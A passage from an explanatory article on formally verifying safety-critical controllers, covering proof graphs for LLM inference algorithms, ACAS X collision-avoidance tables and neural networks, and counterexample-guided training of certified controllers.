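A monitor can also check the assumption while the aircraft is moving. The monitor has no access to the true position, so it checks a version of the assumption that refers only to estimates, and stops the system when an estimate violates it. A model checker confirmed that the monitored system satisfies both safety properties. "Weakest" means weakest among assumptions that use the same information. Limiting the quantities an assumption can refer to never lets it permit more behaviour, and may make it permit less.

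A monitor is of little use if it keeps stopping the aircraft, so the researchers calculated how likely the network was to break the assumption, using error rates measured on 11,108 images. For both versions of the network they tested, the probability approached 1 as the run got longer, though more slowly for the more accurate version. This is to be expected if every step carries some risk. For example, at a risk of 1 per cent per step, the chance of getting through 100 steps is about 37 per cent, and for 500 steps it is below 1 per cent.

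### Proof graphs

These methods all begin with a claim that fails. Sadalski, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *AutoAssumption*, instead begin with algorithms that already work, write down what their proofs assume, and change one assumption at a time to get new algorithms. They wrote proofs for 89 algorithms that make large language models cheaper to run:

- 44 for KV-cache eviction, which discards some of the intermediate results that a model stores about earlier text;
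- 26 for speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts text for a large one to check;
- 19 for weight pruning, which sets some of a model's weights to zero.

Published papers often leave such assumptions unstated, so an AI agent writes each proof mainly from the code that produced the benchmark scores. Every line of code that affects the result must correspond to a definition, an assumption or a theorem. A second agent translates the proof into Lean, which must accept it without gaps.

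The result is a *proof graph*. Its nodes are assumptions, definitions and theorems, and a link shows that one statement cites another. The graph ends in the field's problem statement, which acts as the specification. When an assumption changes, only the statements that cite it, directly or through other statements, may need a new proof. Sadalski and colleagues call these statements the assumption's *impact set*.

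Even if a proof cites an assumption, the theorem may not require it, because another proof might not use it.

### Speculative sampling with two tokens

Speculative sampling is one of the 26 decoding algorithms. A language model generates text in small units called tokens, choosing each at random according to probabilities it calculates. In speculative sampling, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model, called the target, checks them all in one pass. Each possible output should be exactly as likely as if the target had generated all the text itself.

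Suppose there are only two tokens, a and b. The target model gives them probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, and the draft model gives them 0.4 and 0.6. The algorithm accepts a drafted token with probability p/q, where p is the token's target probability and q is its draft probability, or always accepts it if p is larger than q. It therefore always accepts a, and accepts b with probability 0.3/0.6 = 0.5.

| Draft | Probability of this draft | Probability of acceptance | Drafted and accepted | Drafted and rejected |
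|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 0 |
| b | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

After a rejection, the algorithm draws a replacement from the tokens that the draft model proposes too rarely, with probability proportional to p − q. Here only a qualifies, so every rejected b becomes an a. The output is a with probability 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7 and b with probability 0.3, which matches the target distribution.

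The general proof has the same two parts. A token is output as an accepted draft with probability min(p, q) and as a replacement with probability max(0, p − q). The two probabilities always add up to p, however poor the draft model is.

To accept b half the time, the program draws a random number r between 0 and 1 and accepts if r is at most 0.5. The proof assumes that r is independent of the draft. Suppose a programmer saves a step by using one random number for both. The program drafts a if r is below 0.4 and b otherwise, then uses the same r in the acceptance test:

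- r below 0.4: it drafts a and accepts it;
- r from 0.4 to 0.5: it drafts b and accepts it;
- r above 0.5: it drafts b, rejects it and outputs a.

The output is now a with probability 0.9 and b with probability 0.1. The target probabilities, draft probabilities and acceptance rule are unchanged, and only the independence assumption no longer holds. The proof fails at the step that assigns a drafted b a 0.5 probability of passing. The program drafts b only when r is between 0.4 and 1, so a drafted b passes with probability 0.1/0.6, or 1/6. The size of the error also depends on the order in which the program lists the tokens. If it drafted b for r below 0.6 and a otherwise, the output would be a or b with probability 0.5 each.

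Correctness therefore depends on the independence assumption, but a weaker one would also work. For a single token, the acceptance step only requires that b pass half the time when drafted. Independence is easier to arrange because the program can draw a new random number.

Another assumption in the graph is that every round drafts the same number of tokens, n, and that the first i drafts all pass with probability αⁱ, where α is the acceptance rate. Only the theorem about speed cites it. The expected number of tokens from one pass of the target is

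1 + α + α² + … + αⁿ.

In the example, α = 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7, so with four drafts per round the target produces about 2.77 tokens per pass. If the program drafted four tokens in one round and two in the next, this formula would no longer give its speed, but the output probabilities would still be correct. SVIP, a published decoder, varies the draft length by stopping when the draft model becomes uncertain. Sadalski and colleagues caution that the proof for speculative sampling doesn't cover arbitrary stopping rules, so a decoder with a new rule needs its own check.

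They proved that eight published decoders are exact in this sense, including five that had been presented as exact without a proof. The proofs assume exact arithmetic and stated conditions on the cache and on how the program breaks ties.

### Searching over assumptions

To create a new algorithm, an AI agent takes an existing one and drops, weakens or strengthens one of its assumptions, or replaces it with an assumption from another algorithm. The agent writes down the new assumption before writing any code, then works out what has to change. Ideally, the new version has a setting that turns it back into the old one, which gives a simple test of the code. The agent benchmarks the algorithm only after it passes its checks.

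In one case, the agent started from RestoreKV, a cache eviction method that keeps a stored item if any one of several attention heads (parts of the model that look up earlier text) relies on it heavily. The new version uses the heads' average reliance on the item. It scored 75.7 on RULER, a test of how well models use long texts, compared with 73.0 for RestoreKV and 74.1 for the best published method that the researchers ran. Those figures include the 200 questions used during the search, but the gain over RestoreKV also appeared with longer texts and on a different benchmark. Nearly all of the gain came when the method had to shrink the cache to a sixteenth of its size or less.

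Sadalski and colleagues then compared AutoAssumption with two systems that edit code directly, AIDE and OpenEvolve, an open-source version of AlphaEvolve. All three started from RestoreKV with the same language model, and each could benchmark ten algorithms per search. The table gives each system's best score so far on the 200 questions, averaged over three searches.

| System | After 2 algorithms | After 10 algorithms | Range after 10 |
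|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAssumption | 70.7 | 79.3 | 78.8–80.1 |
| OpenEvolve | 76.1 | 79.7 | 78.8–81.3 |
| AIDE | 75.4 | 78.5 | 73.8–80.9 |

RestoreKV scored 72.9, so AutoAssumption's first two attempts were on average worse than the algorithm it started from. By the end, the three systems' scores were too close to rank. AutoAssumption's narrow range is weaker evidence of consistency than it looks, because its three searches made largely the same changes in the same order. The experiment therefore provides no evidence that searching over assumptions finds better algorithms than searching over code. The advantage of searching over assumptions is that each gain has a known cause, since only one assumption changed at a time.

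The proofs do not explain the scores. A proof can establish how much memory an eviction method saves, but not how well the model will answer questions afterwards, which depends on patterns in text that nobody can yet state as assumptions. The choice of assumptions is also partly arbitrary, because a language model divides each algorithm into assumptions. A second attempt might produce a different division and lead to other suggested changes. Sadalski and colleagues have not measured how much the list would vary.

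## What did the loop find in an aircraft collision-avoidance system?

ACAS X, the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System, tells a pilot to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) is developing it to succeed TCAS, which large passenger aircraft already carry. Engineers based TCAS on the geometry of flight paths, but ACAS X looks up its advice in a huge table of scores produced by an optimiser. The table is therefore a candidate, like the tuned motor gain. A research team tried to prove it safe while the FAA's developers were still working on it.

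### A table too large to prove directly

The optimiser works on a Markov decision process, a model in which the current situation and the chosen action determine how likely each next situation is. Dynamic programming then computes each advisory's score by combining its immediate penalty with the average score of the situations that may follow, assuming the best action is chosen in each.

A near collision has a large negative score. Every advisory also has a small negative score, because needless alerts distract pilots. If a near collision scored −10,000 and an advisory scored −1, the optimiser would not issue an advisory that lowered the risk of a near collision by less than 1 in 10,000. Scoring this way results in fewer alerts but slightly less safety.

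The specification covers only safety. It requires that the other aircraft, called the intruder, never be within both 500 ft horizontally and 100 ft vertically of the pilot's own aircraft. This protected zone is shaped like a hockey puck. No table can meet the specification in every situation, because two aircraft may already be too close for any manoeuvre to help.

*Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2015) studied a version called run 13. Run 13 combines two tables, with 698,819 and 38,053,125 points, which together distinguish 648,591,384,375 situations. Symmetry doesn't reduce the work, because any entry could differ from its neighbours, and the aircraft can follow infinitely many paths from each situation. Proving each situation separately, at one second each, would take about 20,000 years, and the next version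 of the table would need new proofs.

The researchers split the problem into three steps:

1. For each advisory, derive the *safe region*, a set of situations in which following the advisory keeps the intruder out of the protected zone.
2. Prove that these regions are correct, without referring to the table.
3. Check whether the table's advice at each point lies in the matching region.

Only the third step depends on the table, and it needs just a few lines of arithmetic per point.

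### One encounter with numbers

Suppose two aircraft fly level at the same height, straight towards each other, and the distance between them shrinks by 500 ft every second. ACAS X tells the pilot to climb at at least 1,500 ft per minute (25 ft per second). The pilot takes 5 seconds to react, flying level until then, and the aircraft then accelerates upwards at a quarter of the acceleration due to gravity (g/4, or about 8 ft/s²).

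The aircraft reaches the advised climb rate after 3.1 seconds of acceleration. If t is the time since the pilot reacted, the height gained in feet is about

4t² for the first 3.1 seconds, and 25t − 39 after that.

The aircraft must be more than 100 ft higher by the time the intruder is 500 ft away horizontally. It has gained 100 ft about 10.6 seconds after the advisory, when t is about 5.6. The intruder covers about 5,280 ft in that time, so the advisory is safe if the intruder is more than about 5,780 ft away when the pilot receives it. From 6,000 ft, the intruder reaches the edge of the zone after 11 seconds, when the aircraft is 111 ft higher. From 5,500 ft, it gets there after 10 seconds, when the aircraft has gained only 86 ft.

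A pilot who climbs harder than necessary only increases the separation. The slowest permitted climb therefore determines the whole safe region.

Jeannin and colleagues also modeled pilots who do the wrong thing before they respond to an advisory, accelerating up or down at as much as g/3 during the delay. In the worst case, the aircraft has lost 134 ft after 5 seconds and is falling at 54 ft per second. It reaches 100 ft above its original height almost 30 seconds after the advisory. The safe distance grows from 5,780 ft to about 15,400 ft, so this cautious assumption can make a good advisory appear to fail.

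Real encounters are rarely head-on, but a change of coordinates reduces them to the head-on case. If the intruder would pass 300 ft to one side, the encounter is equivalent to a head-on approach towards a zone with a half-width of √(500² − 300²) = 400 ft. This works only if both aircraft fly straight when seen from above.

### Proving the regions in KeYmaera

KeYmaera is a theorem prover for hybrid systems, which combine discrete decisions with continuous motion. In the model of ACAS X, the system may keep its current advisory or choose any other whose safe region contains the current situation. The pilot then chooses any acceleration that complies with the advisory, and the aircraft move according to differential equations. This cycle can repeat any number of times. The theorem is that if the first advisory is in its safe region, the intruder never enters the protected zone.

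The researchers wrote each region in two ways. The first requires the intruder to be outside the zone around the slowest permitted path at every future moment. This is convenient for a proof, but a computer can't quickly check every future moment for billions of points. The second gives the boundary directly as pieces of parabolas and straight lines, like the two formulas above. KeYmaera checked a proof that the two versions are equivalent.

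Transferring the safety theorem from one version to the other was tedious because the two are equivalent only under conditions, such as certain constants not being negative. The transfer took more than 200 proof commands, according to *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (Prebet and Platzer, 2026). The paper's new method, which lets a proof use such conditions at the place where a formula changes, needs 16.

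The theorem depends on several assumptions that the model makes explicit:

- The intruder flies in a straight line at constant speed, with no change in its climb or descent.
- The pilot's own aircraft doesn't turn or change its horizontal speed.
- ACAS X knows the positions and velocities of both aircraft exactly.
- After the delay, the pilot complies with the advisory, accelerating at g/4 or more until the aircraft reaches the advised rate.
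- There is one intruder, and it has no collision-avoidance system of its own.

### Fifteen billion counterexamples

Jeannin and colleagues then compared the regions with every point of the table, leaving out one recently added advisory for encounters with several intruders. They called a point a counterexample if the table's advisory was outside its safe region and another advisory would have been inside its own. The ACAS X design allows a pilot 5 seconds to react to a first advisory, but this comparison used delays of 3 seconds and zero.

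| Result | Pilot reacts after 3 seconds | Pilot reacts at once |
|---|---|---|
| Safe, or no advisory passes | 633,430,949,641 (97.7%) | 632,951,653,646 (97.6%) |
| Counterexample | 15,160,434,734 (2.3%) | 15,639,730,729 (2.4%) |

The 97.7 per cent includes points where no advisory passes, so it is not a safety rate. *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016), a longer version of the work, counts such points separately for about 196 billion points at which ACAS X had not yet advised the pilot to do anything. With a 3-second delay and accelerations of up to g/3 during the delay, about 15 billion were counterexamples and 11.6 billion had no advisory that passed. That leaves roughly 86 per cent with a safe advisory.

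In one counterexample from 2015, the intruder is 4,000 ft away horizontally and 1,200 ft higher. The pilot is climbing at 3,000 ft per minute, the intruder is descending at the same rate, and the horizontal distance is shrinking by 180 ft per second. If both aircraft continued this way, they would be at the same height after 12 seconds, while still far apart horizontally, and about 1,000 ft apart vertically when they passed each other. The table's advice is "do not climb". The pilot levels off after gaining 155 ft, the intruder keeps descending, and after 22 seconds they pass only 67 ft apart vertically.

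The advisory creates the danger here. The researchers inspected the table and found that a major cause was an inaccurate estimate of when the aircraft would meet. The developers then began improving that part of the system. The 2016 paper describes a similar "do not climb" case, which the ACAS X team had found independently by simulation.

In another counterexample, the table gives no advice even though the intruder is 150 ft away horizontally, 1,000 ft higher, and descending at 3,000 ft per minute. The model lets the pilot start climbing during the one second before the next advisory is possible. Even if the system then orders the strongest descent available, the intruder catches up about half a minute later and enters the back edge of the zone. The vertical separation is then 99.84 ft, about two inches less than the specification requires. An immediate order to descend would have prevented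 the violation.

In a third case, the aircraft are 17,500 ft apart but closing at 2,350 ft per second, and the pilot is climbing at 10,000 ft per minute. The table again gives no advice. One second without advice and a 3-second reaction time use up more than half of the 7 seconds before the aircraft meet, so the pilot responds too late.

### Real faults and false alarms

The ACAS X developers considered many of the counterexamples false alarms. The theorem required each advisory to remain safe even if the pilot followed it forever, but ACAS X can issue a new one every second. It often starts with a mild instruction, such as "do not climb", and strengthens or reverses it later if necessary. When the developers ran many of the counterexamples through the full system, later advisories resolved them.

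Of the six causes of a failed proof, the one here was a model that was too coarse. Jeannin and colleagues repaired the model by defining a *safeable* advisory, one that is either safe by itself or can still be made safe by a later advisory. They looked at the highest and lowest positions the aircraft could reach before the second advisory took effect, and proved that a strong enough second advisory would make the first one safe. With a 3-second delay for the first advisory and 5 seconds until the pilot follows the second, the number of counterexamples fell from about 15 billion to 278 million. Across all the delays and accelerations they tried, the number ranged from 32 million to 899 million.

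The remaining cases are more worrying, because the table's first choice may already have ruled out a guaranteed escape. In one, the pilot is descending at 2,000 ft per minute and the intruder, 300 ft above, is descending at 3,000. The aircraft are 1,500 ft apart and closing slowly, and on their current courses they would pass about 30 ft apart vertically. The table advises the pilot to keep descending. But ACAS X can order a descent of at most 2,500 ft per minute, which is too slow for the pilot to escape in time. An order to climb at 1,500 ft per minute would have worked.

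Even a safeable counterexample doesn't prove that a collision will follow. The test checks whether a single follow-up advisory would work for every path the pilot might take in the meantime. The real system chooses the follow-up later, after detecting which path the pilot took, so it may have an advisory that works for each path even if no single one works for all of them.

The developers received selected counterexamples as short test encounters for the full system. Jeannin and colleagues also discussed three ways to use the safe regions in the design. First, the optimiser could give prohibitive scores to advisories outside the regions. Second, a separate component could check each advisory in flight and replace any that failed the check. Third, ACAS X could use the regions to adjust its scores in flight, as it already does for other reasons, such as when the ground is close. The first option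 resembles changing the motor's objective to its worst case. The second leaves the table unchanged but adds a component that must also work correctly.

The comparison covered only the points stored in the table and ignored the adjustments made in flight, so it was not a proof about all of ACAS X. Between stored points, the system interpolates the scores and can choose an advisory that is best at neither point. Suppose advisories A, B and C score 10, 8 and 0 at one point and 0, 8 and 10 at the next. Halfway between them the scores are 5, 8 and 5, so the system chooses B. For this reason, Jeannin and colleagues called their comparison a thorough test of the tables and not a verification.

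### An intruder that makes its own decisions

The result depends on the assumption that the intruder flies in a straight line. In the head-on encounter, a pilot who reacts at once gains the necessary 100 ft of vertical separation in 5.6 seconds, so a distance of about 3,300 ft is enough. If the intruder accelerates upwards at just 2 ft/s² during that time, it rises 31 ft, and the separation is only about 70 ft.

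Pilots do react in ways that interfere with each other. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany after TCAS and air traffic control gave conflicting instructions. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2021) therefore models an encounter as a game in which the intruder is an independent player. The pilot has to avoid a near collision whatever the intruder does within its limits.

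In their first model of this kind, the intruder can change its vertical acceleration as often as it likes, up to a limit c in either direction. ACAS X tracks the intruder's position and velocity but not its acceleration, so the pilot has to assume the worst case. The winning strategy is to accelerate at g/4 + c instead of g/4. The two aircraft then still separate with an acceleration of at least g/4, so the formula for the old safe region remains correct. Once they are separating at the required rate, the pilot keeps accelerating at c so that the intruder cannot catch up.

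With c = 2 ft/s², the pilot accelerates at about 10 ft/s² instead of 8. This adds the assumption that the aircraft can do so. If the intruder is more manoeuvrable than the pilot's own aircraft, no such guarantee is possible. The strategy also requires a faster climb than the original advice, reaching about 2,200 ft per minute after 5.6 seconds instead of 1,500. Advisories in this model specify a rate relative to the intruder, which the system has to convert into an instruction for the pilot.

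The earlier theorem covered every way of complying with an advisory, whereas the game theorem guarantees only that at least one way works. Cleaveland and colleagues give the intruder much more freedom but require the pilot to choose a way that works. Other models in the paper let the intruder change the horizontal closing speed within limits, or combine vertical manoeuvres by the intruder with follow-up advisories.

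### Neural networks in place of the table

ACAS Xu is the version for unmanned aircraft, and it can order turns. Its score tables take up about 2 GB, too much for existing aircraft computers. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Claviere, Asselin and colleagues, 2020) reports that developers of an early prototype reduced the size to 2.4 MB by training neural networks to reproduce the scores. The prototype uses 45 networks with 300 neurons each, one for every combination of five possible previous advisories and nine values of the time until the aircraft are at the same height.

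*Reluplex* (2017) introduced an SMT solver for neural networks and tested it on this prototype. The researchers proved properties of single outputs, such as "if the intruder is directly ahead and approaching, the network outputs a turn command". Each proof covers every input in a continuous range, including values between the table's points.

These properties became a standard benchmark. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) still uses ten of them, which make 186 problems across the relevant networks. Early solvers took seconds to days per problem and sometimes didn't finish, while the 2026 competition allows 116 seconds. *Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026), which presents a newer way of bounding network outputs, reports proofs of three of the properties for every network they apply to.

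But a network can order a turn at the right moment and still cause a collision by changing its advice a few seconds later. To rule this out, a proof has to cover the aircraft's motion and the networks' advice throughout the encounter. Claviere and colleagues divided the possible starting positions into 198,764 boxes, subdivided the difficult ones, and proved about 90 per cent of the starting region safe for an intruder flying straight. The method computes ranges that may be too wide, so it could not determine whether the other 10 per cent was safe.

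Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, settled the question for the prototype by working backwards from near collisions. They first rounded positions, speeds and angles to a grid, so that the networks had only finitely many inputs. Starting from every possible near collision, they computed where the aircraft could have been a second earlier, kept the cases in which a network would have given the necessary command, and repeated the step. If they could trace a near collision back to a point where the aircraft were still out of range of each other, they had found an unsafe encounter. They then replayed it with the original networks, without rounding the inputs.

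The method found genuine failures within about a minute. In one, the pilot's aircraft is already moving out of the path of a faster intruder behind it, and the network turns it back into that path. In another, the advice switches from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the collision. At that moment, the angle to the intruder jumps from −180 to 180 degrees. Both angles describe the same direction, but they are very different inputs to the network, and Bak and Tran consider this jump a likely cause.

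The researchers assumed perfect sensors, pilots who obey instantly and an intruder that flies straight. Similar assumptions limited what the proof about the ACAS X table covered, but here they make the counterexamples more convincing, because a slow pilot or a noisy sensor cannot have caused them.

Bak and Tran noticed that in many failures the pilot's aircraft was slow and the intruder was fast. When they limited the pilot's aircraft to speeds between 1,000 and 1,200 ft per second, they could prove that the system with rounded inputs was safe, with collisions checked once a second. The proof took 32 minutes. It doesn't cover the original networks, whose inputs are not rounded, and those networks fail at 964.1 ft per second, just below this range. In 300 million random simulations, unsafe encounters occurred only when the pilot's aircraft was flying at 453 ft per second or slower.

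In *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian (2019) reports that other networks, inspired by ACAS X and built for horizontal or vertical manoeuvres, can be proved safe over whole encounters if the aircraft's movements stay within certain bounds. Under looser bounds, unsafe encounters can occur.

### A network with a list of its mistakes

By 2026, some researchers were trying to prove that a network matches its table exactly. In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) trained networks on two simplified open-source systems, one horizontal and one vertical, and ran them on every point of the original tables. Wherever a network gave the wrong advice, they stored the right advice in a small extra table, which the system checks first. In the best designs, the networks were right on at least 97 per cent of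 the points. Together, the network and extra table gave the same advice as the original table at every point, and were almost 1,000 times smaller for horizontal advice and more than 10 times smaller for vertical advice.

Checking every point was possible because the tables are small. Each horizontal network has 53,792 points to reproduce, and each vertical one has about 4 million. The horizontal number is small partly because both aircraft always fly at 200 ft per second. The full ACAS X systems have up to 10,000 times as many situations. The check also leaves out the values between points, although an earlier version of the method covered whole boxes of inputs for a restricted set of speeds.

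A copy proven equivalent to its original has the same mistakes. A perfect copy of run 13 would still tell the pilot to stop climbing at the wrong moment, so the safe regions are as necessary for a copy as for the original.

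## How do counterexamples feed back into the training of controllers?

With ACAS X, people read the counterexamples and decided what to change. A program can do this too if the design comes from training. *Counterexample-guided inductive synthesis* is a loop between two programs, a learner and a verifier:

1. The learner fits a controller and a certificate to a finite set of sample states.
2. The verifier searches the whole range of states for one where the certificate fails.
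3. If it finds such a state, the state joins the samples and the learner tries again.
4. If it proves that no such state exists, the loop ends with a proved controller.

*Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (Abate, 2025) traces the method to 2006 work on program synthesis. The learner does not have to be reliable, because the loop only outputs designs that pass verification.

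### Lyapunov functions and barrier certificates

The energy-like certificate for the docking controllers belongs to a family called *Lyapunov functions*. Suppose a system should settle at x = 0. A Lyapunov function V gives every state a number such that

- V is 0 at x = 0 and positive everywhere else,
- V falls along every path until the path reaches 0.

A marble in a bowl is a good picture, since friction drains its energy until it rests at the bottom.

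A *barrier certificate* proves the weaker property that the system never enters an unsafe state. It is a function B that is negative at every starting state, positive at every unsafe state, and falling along the system's paths wherever it equals zero. To reach an unsafe state, B would have to rise through zero, which the last condition forbids, so "B is not positive" is an invariant. The system doesn't have to settle anywhere, and B may rise while it is below zero.

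### A poor certificate or an impossible goal

Consider the system

x′ = −x + x³,

where x′ is the rate at which x changes. An engineer wants to prove that x settles at 0 from anywhere between −1.5 and 1.5, and tries V = x². The rate of change of V is

V′ = 2x · x′ = 2x²(x² − 1).

The check fails at x = 1.2, where V′ is about 1.27, so V is rising. V falls only when |x| is below 1, because the factor x² − 1 is negative only there.

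At x = 1.2 the rate x′ is 0.528, so x grows and passes 1.5 after about 0.3 units of time. The path never comes back to 0, so no choice of V can prove that it does.

A learner has no way of knowing this, and may keep repairing V. For example, it could replace x² with x² − x⁴/2, for which

V′ = −2(x − x³)².

At x = 1.2 this is about −0.56, so the repair works for that counterexample. The new function meets both conditions at every nonzero x between −1.4 and 1.4 except −1 and 1. The system does not move at those two points, so no function of x can decrease there. A learner that tested only random samples would almost certainly miss both points and report a certificate for an impossible goal.

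The same system does have a barrier certificate on a smaller range. If x starts between −0.5 and 0.5, and states with |x| ≥ 0.9 are unsafe, then B = x² − 0.64 works. B is zero at x = ±0.8, where its rate of change is −0.46.

Now take a system with two variables:

x′ = −x + 4y, y′ = −y.

With V = x² + y², the check fails at x = y = 1, where V′ = 4. This time the goal is possible, because y dies away from any starting point, and then x does too. But on the path from (1, 1), x climbs to about 1.9 before it falls, and V increases at first. The function x² + 5y² gives more weight to y, and its rate of change is −2(x − 2y)² − 2y², which is negative everywhere except at the origin.

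In both systems, the verifier returns a state where the certificate V rises. The engineer can usually tell whether the problem is in the system or the certificate by simulating the system from that state. If the path escapes, the system itself has to change, but if it settles, a better certificate may exist.

### Why the loop may never end

A controller can change the system. Suppose it adds a push u = −kx to the first system, so that

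x′ = −x + x³ − kx.

Now V = x² changes at the rate 2x²(x² − 1 − k), which is negative over the whole range up to 1.5 if k is above 1.25. Engineers call V a *control Lyapunov function* because in every state some choice of control makes it decrease.

The loop can still miss this easy solution. Suppose the learner raises k by 0.5 after the first counterexample and by half as much each time after that:

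| Round | k | Counterexample | k must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.2 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 1.35 | 0.82 |
| 4 | 0.875 | 1.38 | 0.90 |

Every new k repairs all the counterexamples so far. But k never reaches 1, so the verifier can keep finding new ones forever. If the verifier had returned x = 1.5 in the first round, a learner that fitted its samples would have had to choose a k above 1.25, and the loop would have ended in the next round. Many systems therefore look for the worst violation they can find, usually by gradient ascent, which starts from a random state and moves it in the direction that increases the violation.

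The loop can also run forever if the goal is impossible, the network is too small to represent any valid certificate, or training repairs one state and breaks another. The algorithm in *Learning Neural Controllers for Nonlinear Systems from Data* (Hu, Liu and Wang, 2026) has no limit on the number of rounds. In practice, users set a time limit, and if the loop reaches it, they still don't know whether the controller works.

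### How a verifier bounds a neural network

The controller and the certificate are often both neural networks, many of them made of ReLU units. A ReLU unit returns its input if the input is positive and 0 otherwise, and it is called active when the input is positive. The verifier must bound the network's output over a range of inputs.

A tiny network that computes ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) shows the difficulty. Its output is always 0. Suppose x lies between −1 and 1.

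Interval bounds treat each unit separately. Each unit's output lies between 0 and 1, so the difference lies between −1 and 1. This bound is correct but very loose, like the crude bound on x − gx for the motor.

Linear bounds retain the dependence on x. On this range, ReLU(x) lies between the lines x/2 and (x + 1)/2. The difference is therefore at most (x + 1)/2 − x/2 = 1/2 and, by the same argument, at least −1/2. The lower line could have any slope from 0 to 1. A slope of 0 would give a bound of 1, no better than the interval bound, so some verifiers use gradient methods to choose the slopes as well.

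Splitting on whether a unit is active gives the exact answer. If x is at least 0, both units are active and the output is x − x = 0. If x is at most 0, both are inactive and the output is 0 − 0 = 0. The split helps because each unit is then known to equal x on the range 0 to 1. Plain interval bounds computed separately on that range would be no tighter, since they only place each unit's output between 0 and 1.

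Splitting takes a lot of computation, because n undecided units can produce 2ⁿ cases. Verifiers therefore compute bounds first and split only where the bounds are too loose, a method called branch and bound. They can also give each undecided unit a variable that can only be 0 or 1 and pass the whole problem to a mixed-integer solver, a standard optimisation program for such variables.

Hu and colleagues use smooth units instead of ReLUs, and an SMT solver called dReal. dReal covers the range with boxes and uses interval arithmetic to bound V and V′ on each one. If the bounds don't show whether the condition holds throughout a box, dReal splits it into smaller ones. If a box is still undecided once it is narrower than a set width, dReal returns it as a possible violation. The box may not contain an actual violation, so the researchers sample points around it and add to the training data only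 those that break the condition.

### How large a network can be

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* reports the latest results. Thirteen tools took part, and the main track had 3,373 problems. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of them, or 94 per cent. Like the other leading tools, it combines linear bounds with branch and bound. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Two researchers at Stony Brook University created it in two months with the coding agent Claude Code.

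The networks range from about 100 parameters to 138 million, but the largest figure is a poor guide to what is possible for controllers. The largest network is tested for whether small changes to one particular image, sometimes to a single pixel, can change how it classifies that image. A controller's certificate has to hold in every state in the range, and the competition's networks for such certificates are far smaller. One set of 12 problems, on safety certificates for control tasks with two to six state variables, uses networks with about 1,000 to 4,000 parameters. Three tools solved all 12, proving six certificates and refuting the other six. Another set, on Lyapunov functions for a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane, uses a network with 275 parameters.

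Factors other than size also make problems difficult. Another set has 60 problems about image classifiers trained to be easier to verify. The organisers chose many of these problems because α,β-CROWN had taken a long time or failed on them, and the best tool solved 38 of the 60.

The organisers recorded at least one incorrect result or missing counterexample for eight of the 13 tools. α,β-CROWN had one and Vibecheck had none. When a tool reports a violation, it has to supply the input that causes it, and the organisers run that input through the network. Tools supply no comparable evidence when they report a proof, though the organisers hope to require checkable proofs eventually.

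### Proved controllers with two or three state variables

A learner has an easier job if the certificate meets some of its conditions automatically. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (Ledesma Martin and Pauli, November 2026) uses certificates of the form

V(x) = ½ |G(x) − G(0)|²,

where G is a network with a special structure. Whatever its weights, the distance between two outputs of G is at least μ times and at most ν times the distance between the inputs, for chosen numbers μ and ν. V is therefore positive everywhere except at 0, and the verifier only has to check that it falls at each step.

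The researchers tried this on an inverted pendulum and on a vehicle that follows a circular path. Both systems have two state variables, and the controllers are networks with 177 parameters. Training both networks from random weights often fails, so each controller first learned to imitate a standard linear one. Gradient ascent then found counterexamples during training, and a mixed-integer solver checked the result over a square region of the state space.

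The controller may not work from every state in the square, even if V falls throughout it. In the earlier example, V = x² + 5y² falls throughout the square where x and y are between −1 and 1. But the path from (1, 1) leaves that square, and on a harder system V might rise outside it. Only the states with V below 1 are safe, because they form an ellipse that fits inside the square, and a path with falling V can't leave the ellipse. The ellipse covers about 35 per cent of the square.

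Ledesma Martin and Pauli measured the area of this proved region. They then tried to enlarge it without retraining by checking successive rings around the square until a check failed. The table compares their structured network with a plain quadratic formula for V. With the quadratic formula, they trained only the controller. The figures are averages over five runs on a desktop computer.

| System | Certificate | Proved area | Area after enlargement | Total time |
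|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | Structured network | 132 | 821 | 259 s |
| Pendulum | Quadratic | 60 | 324 | 159 s |
| Path following | Structured network | 13.6 | 24.2 | 156 s |
| Path following | Quadratic | 12.1 | 55.8 | 73 s |

The structured network did much better than the quadratic formula on the pendulum. On path following, the quadratic formula ended with more than twice the area in half the time, so a more flexible certificate isn't always better. Less flexibility also did better in a related pendulum experiment, where a run with ν only twice μ proved an enlarged area of 1,511, while a run with ν equal to 32 times μ, which lets V take very stretched shapes, proved 232.

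For the pendulum, the structured network passed its first full check in all five runs, so the verifier returned no counterexamples. The gradient search had already found the useful counterexamples. Less structured networks needed between five and nine rounds on average, and one kind did not pass within the 15-minute limit in one of its five runs.

All these checks leave out a small region around the target, because V changes so little there that the solver can't reliably distinguish a tiny decrease from none. The researchers acknowledge that their check therefore doesn't prove that the state converges to the target itself.

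Hu and colleagues tried to close this gap with a separate argument. They studied two systems with three state variables each, the chaotic Lorenz system and an iron ball held up by a magnet. They assumed a list of terms that could appear in the equations and worked out the coefficients from 300 measurements of the first system and 50 of the second. For the Lorenz system, dReal proved that the conditions hold when all three variables are between −1 and 1, except inside a ball of radius 0.1. For the magnet system, it did the same in rescaled variables, except inside a ball of radius 0.04.

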